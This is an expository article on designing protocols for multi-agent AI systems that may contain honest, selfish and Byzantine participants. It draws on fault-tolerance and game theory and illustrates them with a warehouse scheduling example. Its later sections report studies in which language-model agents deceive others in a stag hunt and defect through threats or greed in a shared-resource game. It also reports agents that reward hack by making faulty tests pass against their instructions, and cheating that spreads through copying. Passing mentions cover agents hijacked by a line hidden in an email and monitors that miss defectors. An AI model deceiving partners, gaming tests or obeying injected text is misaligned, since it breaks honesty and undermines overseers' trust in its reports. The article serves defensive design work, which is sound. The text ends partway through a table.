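# Designing multi-agent AI protocols for honest, selfish and malicious participants

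## Three kinds of participant and what a protocol can promise them

A protocol is a set of rules for a joint task that specifies which messages each participant sends, when it sends them, and what it does with the messages it receives. The servers behind a replicated database run one, and so do Internet routers. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act on an owner's behalf, need one when several of them keep a shared record or divide up work. If the agents belong to different owners, nobody controls all of them. Some may follow the rules even when it is against their interests, others may break them when they benefit from doing so, and a few may be broken or hostile.

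Two fields have theories about such groups. Distributed computing studies machines that cooperate by exchanging messages, and since the late 1970s its researchers have asked how a group can reach a sound result even when some members fail. Game theory studies how the choices of rational players combine to produce outcomes, which are judged by the players' own preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) combined the two fields. Its BAR model is named for the Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants it allows in one system.

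### Seven agents and one delivery schedule

Suppose seven manufacturers share a warehouse with a single unloading bay. Each has an AI purchasing agent that orders parts and books the trucks. No firm would let a competitor run the delivery schedule, so every agent keeps its own copy and they all follow a protocol to update it. The agents take turns proposing a booking, such as Tuesday at nine for a load of steel. The others check with the supplier that the order exists and that the load fits the slot, which takes each of them a few model calls. If an agent finds the booking valid, it signs it and sends the signature to all the others. An agent may sign only one booking for any slot. A booking enters the schedule once five of the seven agents have signed it. A working version needs further rounds, for instance to replace a proposer that has stopped responding, but these rules are enough to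 show what can go wrong.

The firms want two things from the schedule. It must never give Tuesday at nine to two trucks, and every proper request must eventually get a booking. Computer scientists call the first requirement safety and the second liveness. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) informally describes safety as meaning that some "bad thing" does not happen, and liveness as meaning that a "good thing" eventually does. Formally, a breach of safety happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone, whereas a breach of liveness never shows in any finite stretch of time, because the missing booking might still arrive later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a program's execution combines one safety property and one liveness property, so a designer needs no third kind of requirement to specify one.

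Safety and liveness are each easy to guarantee alone. A booking schedule can be safe by never accepting a booking, or live by accepting every booking immediately. The two properties also rest on different assumptions about the network. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol for replicated services, in which several machines each hold a copy of the same data. The protocol stays safe however slowly messages travel, but its liveness depends on the assumption that delays do not grow indefinitely. Some such assumption was necessary because earlier work had shown that no protocol can guarantee agreement in a network without any limit on delay.

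Whether the agents will do their part depends on their utility, which is the benefit a participant gets from an outcome minus its costs. Aiyer and colleagues count computation, storage, bandwidth, electricity and the threat of fines among the costs, and use of the service as the benefit. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant can increase its utility by changing only its own strategy.

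Suppose, for illustration, that a sound schedule is worth 10 a week to each firm and a week's checks cost 1. If agents that check also notice and exclude any agent that skips, then an agent whose colleagues all check gets 9 for checking and 0 for skipping, so universal checking is a Nash equilibrium. If nobody can tell who has checked, an agent that skips gets the full 10, and universal checking is no longer an equilibrium.

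Even when following the protocol is an equilibrium, universal shirking can be one too. Suppose all seven agents skip their checks, bad bookings slip in, and the schedule is then worth only 4. An agent that starts checking on its own gets 3, because the other six can still supply five signatures without it. The definition does not pick between the two equilibria, so Aiyer and colleagues assume that all selfish participants will follow the protocol if it is a Nash equilibrium. The definition also considers only agents that deviate alone, and two that deviate together may both gain. For coalitions, Joseph Halpern and other theorists use a stricter notion called (k,t)-robustness.

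### Honest, selfish and Byzantine

An honest participant follows the protocol exactly, even when it would gain by deviating. Aiyer and colleagues call such participants "altruistic", and other writers call them "obedient" or "acquiescent". "Honest" here describes only conduct within the protocol. An honest purchasing agent may haggle with suppliers, but it performs every check the protocol requires and signs a rival's valid booking even for a slot its own firm wanted.

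A selfish participant, called "rational" in most of the literature, deviates from the protocol if and only if this raises its own utility. In the schedule, it signs without checking when no one can tell, and it delays a rival's proposal if this might free a slot for its owner. It does not send garbled messages, because its owner gains nothing from them. Aiyer and colleagues add two assumptions about how such a participant decides. If deviating and following the protocol give it equal utility, it follows the protocol, on the reasoning that deviating takes some effort. It also assumes that the number of Byzantine participants is as large as possible and that they all behave in whatever way hurts it most.

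A Byzantine participant may do anything. It might tell three agents that Tuesday at nine is for steel and the other three that it is for timber. It might approve every booking it sees, or stop answering. It counts as Byzantine whatever the reason. Its owner may want to sabotage a competitor, a line hidden in a supplier's email may have hijacked it, or an update may have scrambled its dates.

Byzantine faults include accidental malfunctions as well as deliberate attacks, though the name misleads people on this point. It comes from a story about treacherous generals in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), but the paper opens with the problem of malfunctioning components that give conflicting information to different parts of a computer system. Castro and Liskov likewise list both malicious attacks and software errors as causes of Byzantine behaviour. Grouping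 these causes together helps a designer because a proof that covers every possible behaviour covers both bugs and sabotage, and nobody has to find out which one is occurring.

Aiyer and colleagues also count as Byzantine any participant that pursues a utility function other than the one the designer assumed, such as one that values harm to others, and selfish participants that collude. A perfectly rational agent can therefore be Byzantine. The label means that the designer could not predict how the participant would behave, and we can infer little from it about the participant's motives.

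### Why at most a third may be Byzantine

In the older theory of fault tolerance, every participant is either correct or Byzantine. Its best-known result is that agreement among n participants, of whom up to t may be Byzantine, requires n ≥ 3t + 1. Four participants can tolerate one Byzantine member, seven can tolerate two, and a hundred can tolerate 33.

The rule of five signatures in the delivery schedule comes from the same arithmetic, which Liskov (2010) explains in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. If two of the seven agents are Byzantine and the other five are honest, the Byzantine agents may refuse to answer, so the group must be able to proceed with five signatures. But the two silent agents may instead be honest ones on a slow connection, in which case both Byzantine agents are among the five that signed.

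Suppose two different bookings for Tuesday at nine each collect five signatures. That makes ten signatures from seven agents, so at least three agents signed both. At most two agents are Byzantine, so at least one of the three is honest. But an honest agent signs only one booking per slot, so the double booking cannot happen.

Any set of participants large enough to act for the whole group is a quorum. In general a quorum has n − t members, and two quorums share at least

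2(n − t) − n = n − 2t

members. At least one shared member is sure to be honest only if n − 2t is greater than t, which gives n ≥ 3t + 1.

The scheme fails with six agents if two are Byzantine, and the designer can only choose whether it loses safety or liveness. Requiring four signatures loses safety, because two quorums may share only the two Byzantine agents. Those two can sign the steel booking with one pair of honest agents and the timber booking with the other pair, which double-books the bay. Requiring five signatures loses liveness, because the Byzantine agents can stay silent, and the remaining four can then never book anything.

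Signatures do not remove the 3t + 1 bound in a network like the Internet. Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating t traitors requires at least 3t + 1 participants when a traitor can misreport what others told it, and that unforgeable signed messages lift this limit. But they also assumed that a participant can detect the absence of a message, which it cannot do reliably over the Internet because a missing message may only be delayed. The participants in Castro and Liskov's protocol sign or otherwise authenticate their messages and still need 3t + 1 members, the minimum for any protocol to provide both safety and liveness under those conditions.

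Agreement also does not make the contents true. Castro and Liskov give the example of a faulty file system client that writes garbage into a shared file, and the copies agree on the garbage. If a purchasing agent books a slot for steel that its firm does not need, seven identical schedules will show the booking.

### Where each of the older models breaks

Older models treat either everyone as selfish or everyone who deviates as Byzantine. Aiyer and colleagues argue that neither model works for systems with many owners.

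An incident from the early commercial Internet counts against the purely selfish model. Networks announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach, the neighbours pass this on, and traffic follows the announcements. At 11:30 a.m. on 25 April 1997, a router with the network number AS 7007 received about 23,000 routes from a smaller provider. The next day, in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, Bono (1997) told other operators that his company had not filtered what that provider could send. The router had split the address blocks into smaller ones and erased the record of the networks each route ran through, for reasons its operators could not yet explain, and had sent out more than 73,000 routes. Routers prefer specific routes and short paths, so they favoured the false routes over the true ones.

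The staff cut the connection to Sprint, a large carrier, at 11:45 and unplugged everything at 12:15. This did not help much because Sprint's network kept passing the routes on, and complaints came in until late afternoon. According to a report in the RISKS Digest (1997), Internet providers lost contact with nearly all the American backbone operators, some of them for up to three hours.

Bono wrote that his company had not acted maliciously and that he was not sure he could repeat the event if he tried. A theory that predicts behaviour from gain would have wrongly predicted that the router would keep working. Fines might have persuaded the company to install the missing filter, but they have no effect on a fault that the owner does not know about. *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services* (Martin, 2007) uses the incident to show how much damage one faulty node can do in a system without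 Byzantine tolerance.

The purely Byzantine model fails for the opposite reason: too many participants may deviate. Gnutella was a file-sharing network where every user could download files and offer their own. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled its messages over 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared nothing, while the top 1% of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all responses. The free riders' machines worked, but uploading brings a user no personal benefit and some inconvenience, as *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) explains, so not sharing was the rational choice.

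Gnutella ran no agreement protocol, so the bound on Byzantine participants did not apply to it, but the figure suggests how common deviation becomes when it saves effort and carries no penalty. If a designer classes every such user as Byzantine, a group of 100 has about 70 Byzantine participants, and the bound allows only 33. The exact share is not important, because selfish participants have similar reasons to deviate and in the worst case all of them will. Martin points out that many problems, including agreement, have no solution when every participant is Byzantine.

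The label also discards useful information. A free rider doesn't want to corrupt anyone's files. It wants to save bandwidth, and it will share as soon as sharing benefits it more than not sharing. Incentives therefore work on a free rider but not on the broken router.

### Two guarantees for a mixed group

In the BAR model, the bound t applies only to Byzantine participants, and all the others may be selfish. Protocols must then provide safety and liveness to every honest or selfish participant, whereas in the older theory they had to provide them to every correct participant. Aiyer and colleagues define two ways to achieve this.

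A protocol has incentive-compatible Byzantine fault tolerance (IC-BFT) if it guarantees its safety and liveness properties and if following it exactly is in the best interest of every selfish participant. To prove this, the designer first shows that the properties hold when everyone except the Byzantine participants follows the protocol. The designer then shows that the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no selfish participant gains by deviating alone.

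BAR tolerance is a weaker requirement. Selfish participants may deviate from the protocol, but its properties must hold despite every deviation they would choose and despite the Byzantine participants. Suppose the delivery protocol also requires each agent to send the others a daily summary, so that a copy that has fallen behind catches up faster. Selfish agents leave the summary out because sending it takes resources and doesn't benefit them. If the schedule stays free of double bookings and every request still gets its answer without any summaries, the protocol can be BAR-tolerant. It is not IC-BFT, because selfish agents do not follow it exactly.

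Every IC-BFT protocol is also BAR-tolerant. BAR tolerance requires a protocol's guarantees to hold despite any profitable deviation by selfish participants, and under an IC-BFT protocol there are no such deviations because exact compliance is best for all of them. Martin expresses this with a "rational envelope", the set of protocols from which a selfish participant may choose. For an IC-BFT protocol, the envelope contains only the suggested protocol.

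Aiyer and colleagues, who built a cooperative backup service called BAR-B on these ideas, insist on proofs for both guarantees. Participants can invent tactics the designer didn't foresee, so a protocol that survives every attack the designer thought of may still fail. But the proofs hold only for the utility function the designer wrote down. Suppose an IC-BFT version of the delivery protocol assumes that each firm cares only about its own deliveries and costs, but three of the seven firms privately instruct their agents to value a competitor's delay. Those three agents now count as Byzantine, and a group of seven can tolerate only two.

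## Deciding what to assume about the participants

These proofs apply only when their assumptions are true, so before choosing a protocol, the designer of the delivery schedule should write down what the seven agents want, what they believe about one another and who decides which agents may take part. Aiyer and colleagues made these choices for their backup service with particular users in mind: 30 co-workers with home computers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations with refurbished machines. Assumptions that were safe for those users may not hold for AI purchasing agents.

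### What selfish participants want

Aiyer and colleagues kept their utility function simple by assuming that a participant cares how much work it does, but not what order it does the work in or who asked for it. This assumption would be wrong in the warehouse, where an agent has reason to check a rival's booking last. Aiyer and colleagues suggest hiding the requester's identity or the contents of the request until the participants have committed to carrying it out. The schedule could hide the firm's name, but the agents have to see an order to check it with the supplier, and the order may reveal whose it is. If it does, the designer must add the preference for checking rivals' bookings last to the utility function and prove again that following the protocol is best.

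Overlooking a possible move is as damaging as overlooking a preference. *SoK* (Azouvi and Hicks, 2019), a survey of game-theoretic models for cryptocurrencies, gives an example from Bitcoin. Bitcoin's participants, called miners, compete to add the next block of payments to a shared ledger, and the winner collects a reward. An early analysis found a Nash equilibrium in which all miners behave as the standard software does. Other researchers then described selfish mining, an option the early model had left out, in which a miner keeps a new block secret for a while. This gives the miner a head start on the next block, while its competitors waste computing power on a chain that is already out of date.

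Incentives can change what participants want. Azouvi and Hicks recount an experiment in which nurseries fined parents for collecting their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later, and they kept doing so after the fine ended. A small fine for skipped checks could likewise make selfish participants of honest firms that had done the checks from a sense of duty.

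Aiyer and colleagues also assume that a selfish participant's long-term benefit from taking part exceeds its costs, but they need this only for liveness. A participant that gains nothing does no work for the protocol, but it does not undermine safety. Suppose three of the seven firms receive so few trucks that the schedule is worth only 0.5 a week to each, while the checks still cost 1. Their agents stop answering. The other four cannot supply the five signatures a booking needs, so nobody gets a new booking, but no slot goes to two trucks.

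The burden of following a protocol can also grow during a run. In the protocol of Aiyer and colleagues, every participant stores undelivered messages for a member that has stopped responding, and after a long silence this storage might become a greater burden than the service is worth. They therefore assume that every non-Byzantine participant answers within a fixed time, one week in their prototype. If an honest participant has a longer outage, the others record it as faulty and stop communicating with it.

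The rule that selfish participants follow the protocol in a tie matters because Aiyer and colleagues create ties on purpose. When a proposal is late, their protocol lets a participant send a time-out message in place of the proposal. They padded this message to the length of the longest possible proposal so that a false time-out saves no bandwidth. If the real proposal is just as long, both messages use the same bandwidth, and only the tie rule keeps a selfish participant truthful.

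The effort of deviating plausibly justifies the rule if an owner would have to rewrite software to deviate. But a language-model agent can deviate by skipping a step, which takes less effort than doing it. A designer should therefore make compliance strictly better than deviation for such agents, if only slightly.

### What they believe and who may join

Whether a selfish participant complies can depend on how many Byzantine participants it expects. Aiyer and colleagues assume that it expects the worst, because the benefit it gets from the service far outweighs the burden of sending messages. Their protocol needs 3t + 2 participants to tolerate t Byzantine ones, so it needs eight to tolerate two. A proposer then needs answers from five of the other seven. If it fails to send a participant a required message, that participant ignores it from then on. A proposer that expects two Byzantine participants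 to stay silent therefore sends every message, because if it skipped one participant, it could count on only four answers. But if it expects all the others to answer, it can skip one and still get six answers, which is more than it needs. Agents that have seen no faults for a year might come to expect this.

Aiyer and colleagues count colluders as Byzantine, which keeps the proofs valid but means that every member of a cartel counts toward the limit t. If three of the seven firms agree that one agent will check and the other two will sign on its word, they exceed the limit of two, even though none of them wants to damage the schedule. A designer who expects such agreements can set a separate limit k on the size of selfish coalitions.

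Both limits depend on someone controlling who joins. In the backup service, a trusted authority admits the members and ties each one to a single cryptographic key. Aiyer and colleagues give three reasons for this. It justifies the assumption that Byzantine participants are few, it makes members consider the long-term consequences of their conduct, and it lets the group fine or shame the real owner of a machine that misbehaves. They excluded networks that anyone can join because one attacker could register a hundred identities there, and no value of t would be safe. The warehouse operator could act as the authority and issue one key to each firm. The operator could not tell from the keys, however, whether several firms use the same AI model or have hired the same vendor to run their agents.

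### A deceiver in a four-player game

All these assumptions treat a participant's class as fixed for the whole run. That suits a server whose software stays the same, but a language-model agent chooses its next action based on the text in its context. That text includes messages from other agents, which may change how it behaves.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studied such changes in a Stag Hunt, a game about whether to risk a joint effort. Each of four agents hunts either stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that hunts hare always gets 3, and one that hunts stag while anyone else hunts hare gets 0. Hunting stag therefore scores more on average than hunting hare only if the chance that all three others hunt stag is above 30%. Before each choice, every agent broadcasts a non-binding one-word message, which economists call cheap talk.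 Each trial lasted five rounds. The agents could see everything that had happened in the trial and were prompted to maximise their own scores. The study ran 720 trials with models from six families.

In the main line-up, all four agents hunted stag together in 77% of rounds. The researchers then replaced one agent with a script that always announced "stag" but hunted hare. The figure had to fall to 0%, because one hare hunter spoils the hunt, so the drop is not evidence about the models. The other three agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, and 50% on average over the five rounds, even though they could not earn any points by doing so.

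The models behaved differently from one another, which the average doesn't show. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for good after the first betrayal in every trial, while Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28 trials. The models that stopped cooperating earned 2.42 points a round, and those that persisted earned 0.45. An agent that gets nothing in the first round and hunts hare in the other four averages 2.4 points, so Mixtral and DeepSeek did about as well as an agent could without foreseeing the betrayal.

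Mixtral and DeepSeek behaved as selfish participants would, but Qwen and Llama should not be called honest. An honest participant follows the rules even at a loss, and no rule in this game required anyone to hunt stag. Qwen was trying to raise its own score and misjudged how. After four betrayals, it reasoned that the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players". The BAR model assumes that selfish participants correctly work out what is best for them. An agent that pursues its own gain but miscalculates can break a protocol it would have been better off following, and the designer then has to count it as Byzantine. Simple slips have the same effect. In 29 of 12,600 responses, an agent's written reasoning favoured one choice but its output gave the other.

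Continuing to hunt stag is sometimes the right choice. In another condition, the deceiver hunted hare only half the time. Hunting stag then pays 5 on average if the other two ordinary agents always join in, and it beats hunting hare if the chance that both do so is above 60%. Cooperation among the three ordinary agents fell from 97% in the first round to 48% in the fifth. El Mir and colleagues report that this deceiver earned 11% more than the others, 2.64 points against 2.37, but the margin of error on each figure is far larger than the gap.

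Some models also moved from one category to another when the line-up changed. In two line-ups of four players, GPT-4o ended up hunting hare permanently in all 27 trials, and in 12 of them it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In groups of five and six, it ended up hunting hare permanently in only 10 of 27 trials, which put it among the persistent models. The larger groups also contained a different mix of models, so either the group size or the mix could explain the change.

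The prompt also affected cooperation. With no deceiver present, agents told that they could see only their two neighbours' words managed a joint stag hunt in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same words without telling the agents, and also left out the number of players, they managed it in every round. The split between models disappeared too, and El Mir and colleagues conclude that the prompt had caused it. They suggest that agents in the 5% condition worried about players they could not see, but the prompt encouraged this worry by instructing them to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate.

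### Agents that wait for a trigger

The scripted deceiver gave itself away in the first round. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, also studied agents that behave well for longer. In their simulation, four agents share a resource such as a fish stock. Each round they negotiate in ordinary language and then decide how much to take, and the stock collapses if they take too much. One of the four follows a plan for one of six uncooperative behaviours:

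| Behaviour | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share |
| Strategic deception | Makes cooperative promises while planning to break them |
| Threat | Demands concessions and threatens harm if the others refuse |
| Punishment | Harms rule-breakers or competitors, even at its own expense |
| First-mover advantage | Acts early so that the others must accept worse terms |
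| Panic buying | Takes too much because it fears that others are about to |

When all four agents cooperated and ran on GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini, the stock survived all 12 rounds in every run, with no overuse. One uncooperative agent could cause collapse within 1 to 7 rounds, and the stock lasted 6.0 rounds on average with GPT-5-mini and 5.2 with GPT-4.1-mini. Greedy agents and first movers did the fastest damage.

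Groups of weaker models failed even without a defector. Cooperative agents running on Llama 3.3 70B preserved the stock in only a fifth of runs, and those running on Mistral-7B exhausted it after about one round. Kulshreshtha and colleagues had not told these agents to misbehave, but that is not enough to class them as honest, because an honest participant must also be able to do what the protocol asks.

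The punisher and the panic buyer are the hardest to fit into a fixed class. In one plan that Kulshreshtha and colleagues print, the punisher takes six to eight units a round for six rounds, within a limit of eight, and warns the others to do the same. After another agent takes 15, the punisher takes 40 in every remaining round. The panic buyer likewise cooperates until the stock falls below some level. Before the trigger, either agent can act exactly as an honest one would, so its record can't be used to tell them apart.

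Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tested defences that used language models to spot the defector. These detected some of the behaviours and largely missed others. To make the test hard, the researchers generated five plans at a time and chose among them partly by how difficult each would be to detect. But the scoring was rough, and one greedy plan got full marks for being hard to detect even though its agent announced "Maximum extraction mode" in the first round.

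Retaliation does not make an agent Byzantine if the protocol calls for it. The protocol of Aiyer and colleagues, for example, requires participants to ignore a participant that withheld a message. The fishing agents had no agreed penalty, so no one could tell whether 40 units a round was enforcement or sabotage. Writing the penalties into the protocol settles such cases in advance.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

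The bad agents in these two experiments were designed to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether ordinary agents start breaking a rule after seeing another agent break it. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway was reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

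In Vaid's experiments, all agents ran on the same model with the same weights. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one line in the teams' instructions, which said that the system would accept any submission that passed the tests agents could see. When agents working alone were given that line, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed for teams, 4 of 68 agents did. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

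Selfishness explains part of this pattern. An agent that wants its work accepted has a reason to cheat once it learns that cheating works. But many agents also copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, about a third, still cheated. Vaid proposes that the "accepted" label acts as permission, and that the record shows a working method to agents whose correct code keeps failing. A designer who assumed purely selfish agents would have wrongly expected rejection to stop the copying.

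Vaid tested how far cheating spreads from a single agent in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and submissions were unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, 11% of the ordinary agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, which a third of the agents worked on, nobody cheated. How far cheating spreads thus depends heavily on the task, and the study used only programming problems with faulty tests.

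What to assume also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so one good result does not show that a developer's models will be honest everywhere.

Honest agents could deter others from cheating if they spoke up early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A single warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated.

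Something similar has happened outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. It adds that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board may have spread methods among agents that were already misbehaving, and corrupted few honest ones.

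### How many participants a moving fault requires

Distributed computing has a model for participants that turn Byzantine and later recover. In the mobile Byzantine model, at most t participants are faulty at any one time, but the faults can move to different participants as the run goes on, so that over a long run everyone may have been faulty at some point. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, compare four versions of the model, all for networks that work in synchronised rounds. The versions need different numbers of participants to reach agreement:

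| How the fault moves | What a recovered participant does in the next round | Requirement | Smallest group for t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only along with messages | Knows that it was corrupted | n > 3t | 7 |
| Freely between rounds | Knows that it was corrupted and stays silent | n > 4t | 9 |
| Freely between rounds | Does not know, and sends everyone the same message, which may be wrong | n > 5t | 11 |
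| Freely between rounds | Does not know, and sends messages that the fault prepared, which may all differ | n > 6t | 13 |

The last three rows follow a pattern that Bonomi and colleagues explain for approximate agreement, in which the participants only have to settle on numbers that lie close together. For a common family of algorithms, the group must satisfy

n > 3a + 2s + b

where a participants may send different wrong messages to different members, s send the same wrong message to everyone, and b fail in a way that everybody notices, such as staying silent. When faults move freely, up to t participants are faulty now and up to t more have just recovered. The faulty ones always contribute 3t. The recovered ones add t if they stay silent, 2t if they send everyone the same wrong message, and 3t if their messages differ.

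It therefore helps a great deal if an agent can tell that something has corrupted it. But the model also assumes that every participant keeps a copy of the correct program in memory that no fault can alter, and reloads it when the fault leaves. For a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent is restarting with the original instructions and an empty context. Vaid's results suggest that this mostly works. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first team record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. However, the fresh agents started with an empty team record. A restarted purchasing agent that goes back to a schedule full of accepted shortcuts may soon copy them again.

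A fault that spreads is a bigger problem, because the mobile model lets faults move but never lets their number exceed t. In Vaid's networks of 256, 191 agents were neither planted cheaters nor planted honest agents. If 30% of them cheat, the network has about 58 cheaters, including the planted one. If each cheater were a Byzantine participant in an agreement protocol, 256 members would be enough for the second row of the table but too few for the third, and the number of cheaters was still rising when the experiment ended. A protocol designer has to limit the spread before relying on any value of t, for instance by hiding submissions from other agents until they pass a check that the submitters cannot see.

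### Rules for classifying AI agents

A designer should assign each agent a class for a particular setting, which includes the agent's model, its instructions, the other participants and the records it can read. The designer has to reconsider the class when any of these change. A model that follows the rules in solo tests may break them in a team, as the agents in Vaid's experiments did. The bound t must cover the largest number of participants that could be Byzantine at the same time, including any that were honest at the start.

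Agents with the same owner need a limit that applies to them as a group. The owner cares about their combined result and can tell one to take a loss to benefit another, so it is not enough to prove that no single agent gains by deviating. If the designer knows what the owner wants, he or she can treat the agents as one selfish coalition. Otherwise, the designer should treat them as Byzantine.

Copies of one model may need the same treatment even if their owners are rivals, because the copies may react to the same message in the same way. In the four-player games of El Mir and colleagues, Mixtral stopped cooperating after a betrayal in all 45 trials where it was not the deceiver. If one misleading email could corrupt every copy that reads it, all the copies that might read it count towards t, even if they are not conspiring.

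Participants with unknown goals belong in the Byzantine class, as do those who cannot competently pursue their known goals, at least when their mistakes break the protocol. Azouvi and Hicks describe another scheme that separates faulty participants from adversarial ones. This distinction does not affect the calculation of t, but it helps when choosing a remedy, since a repair helps with faulty participants and a fine may deter adversarial ones.

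A designer who puts every doubtful agent in the Byzantine class soon has more of them than the protocol can tolerate. Suppose three of the seven firms use purchasing agents that run on the same model, and a single message might corrupt all three. Then t is 3 and the schedule needs ten participants. The firms could instead agree to run no more than two agents on the same model, so that seven participants are enough, provided that nothing else goes wrong at the same time.

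## How many selfish and Byzantine participants a protocol can tolerate

A designer who knows what colluding firms want can count them separately from Byzantine participants, using k for the size of the largest coalition of selfish participants and t for the number of Byzantine ones. Theorists who do this start with a problem that a trusted outsider could solve for the participants, then ask when the participants could solve it themselves just by exchanging messages.

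### Doing without a trusted mediator

A mediator is a third party that every participant trusts and can talk to. Suppose each firm in the warehouse privately knows what a late delivery would cost it. The agents could report these figures to the warehouse operator, who would work out the cheapest schedule and tell each agent only its own slots. Halpern (2008) notes in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that a mediator also makes Byzantine agreement trivial, because the general can send an order to the mediator, who sends the same order to every soldier.

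But the firms may not want the operator to see their costs. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, consider three companies that could hire an auditing firm to mediate, but argue that alliances on the Internet shift so often that a group may have no time to find a mediator everyone trusts. They therefore study when cheap talk, the free and non-binding messages that the stag hunters also used, can replace a mediator. Participants must still trust that nobody intercepts their private messages, and in some cases they must trust whoever issues their cryptographic keys.

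To replace the mediator, a cheap-talk protocol must lead to the same actions with the same probabilities, whatever private information the participants hold. It must also be as resistant to deviation as the mediated arrangement. A protocol that produced the right schedule but leaked a rival's costs along the way might fail the second requirement, because an agent could use the leak to choose a profitable lie.

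### Coalitions that gain and bystanders that lose

Resistance to deviation has two parts, one of which concerns coalitions. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) illustrates it with three pirates who have 300 coins to share. Each pirate cooperates or defects. If exactly two defect, they take 150 coins each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each pirate gets 100. Cooperation by all three is a Nash equilibrium because a lone defector still gets 100 coins, but any two pirates can gain 50 coins each by defecting together.

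A protocol is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k participants can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. The pirates' agreement is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. Abraham and colleagues also define strong k-resilience, under which no deviation by such a coalition can benefit even one member. This version suits cases where one member controls the others or can pay them to go along. Both versions have the same thresholds, and both allow members to talk privately while they deviate, since pooling information can sometimes make a deviation profitable.

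The limit k applies to how many selfish participants deviate together, not to how many there are, so all seven purchasing agents may be selfish.

The other part concerns participants who follow the protocol. Halpern describes n agents at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 each and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for every k. Yet if even one agent leaves, perhaps because its software crashed, all the others get 0 instead of 2.

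A protocol is t-immune if this cannot happen: for every group of up to t deviators, and whatever they do,

payoff of each non-deviator ≥ its payoff when everyone follows the protocol.

The definition does not specify what the deviators want. In the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Halpern (2008) explains that malicious participants' goals are hard to determine, since one may want to delay a decision and another to cause disagreement.

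A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune and remains k-resilient whatever up to t Byzantine participants do, even if they help the coalition. A Nash equilibrium is the special case with k = 1 and t = 0. For IC-BFT, Aiyer and colleagues had to assume that selfish participants expect the worst from the Byzantine ones. Robustness is stricter in this respect, because a coalition cannot gain by deviating, whatever it expects the Byzantine participants to do. Many games have no (k,t)-robust equilibrium, and there is generally none when sending messages lowers the sender's payoff.

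*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) had earlier proposed an equilibrium for groups with k faulty players (t in our notation). Following the plan must be each non-faulty player's best choice if the other non-faulty players follow it too, no matter who the faulty players are or what they do. This is a Nash equilibrium when t = 0, while t = n − 1 requires the plan to be best for each player whatever everyone else does.

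Eliaz's equilibrium has no immunity condition, so Byzantine players can lower the other players' payoffs without breaking it. If a Byzantine agent sends a truck that breaks down and blocks the bay for a week, the other firms lose their deliveries, but the equilibrium still holds as long as none of them could have done better by breaking the rules. Eliaz addresses such harm separately, by requiring the whole mechanism to produce an outcome the planner wants even after any t players deviate. His main theorem covers groups of at least three with t below n/2 − 1, so seven players can include two faulty ones. This bound is not comparable with the ones below, because Eliaz assumes a planner who sets the rules of the game, players who know one another's preferences, and no coalitions of selfish players.

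### Five thresholds

Abraham and colleagues worked out how large a group must be to replace a mediator in a synchronous network, where messages travel in rounds and each arrives before the next round starts. The answer depends on what else the participants have:

| n must be greater than | What the participants need | Guarantee | Smallest group for k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3k + 3t | Nothing further | Exact | 10 |
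| 2k + 3t | A punishment strategy and known utilities | Exact, but with no fixed limit on running time | 8 |
| 2k + 2t | Broadcast | Small error | 7 |
| k + 3t | Cryptography | Small error | 6 |
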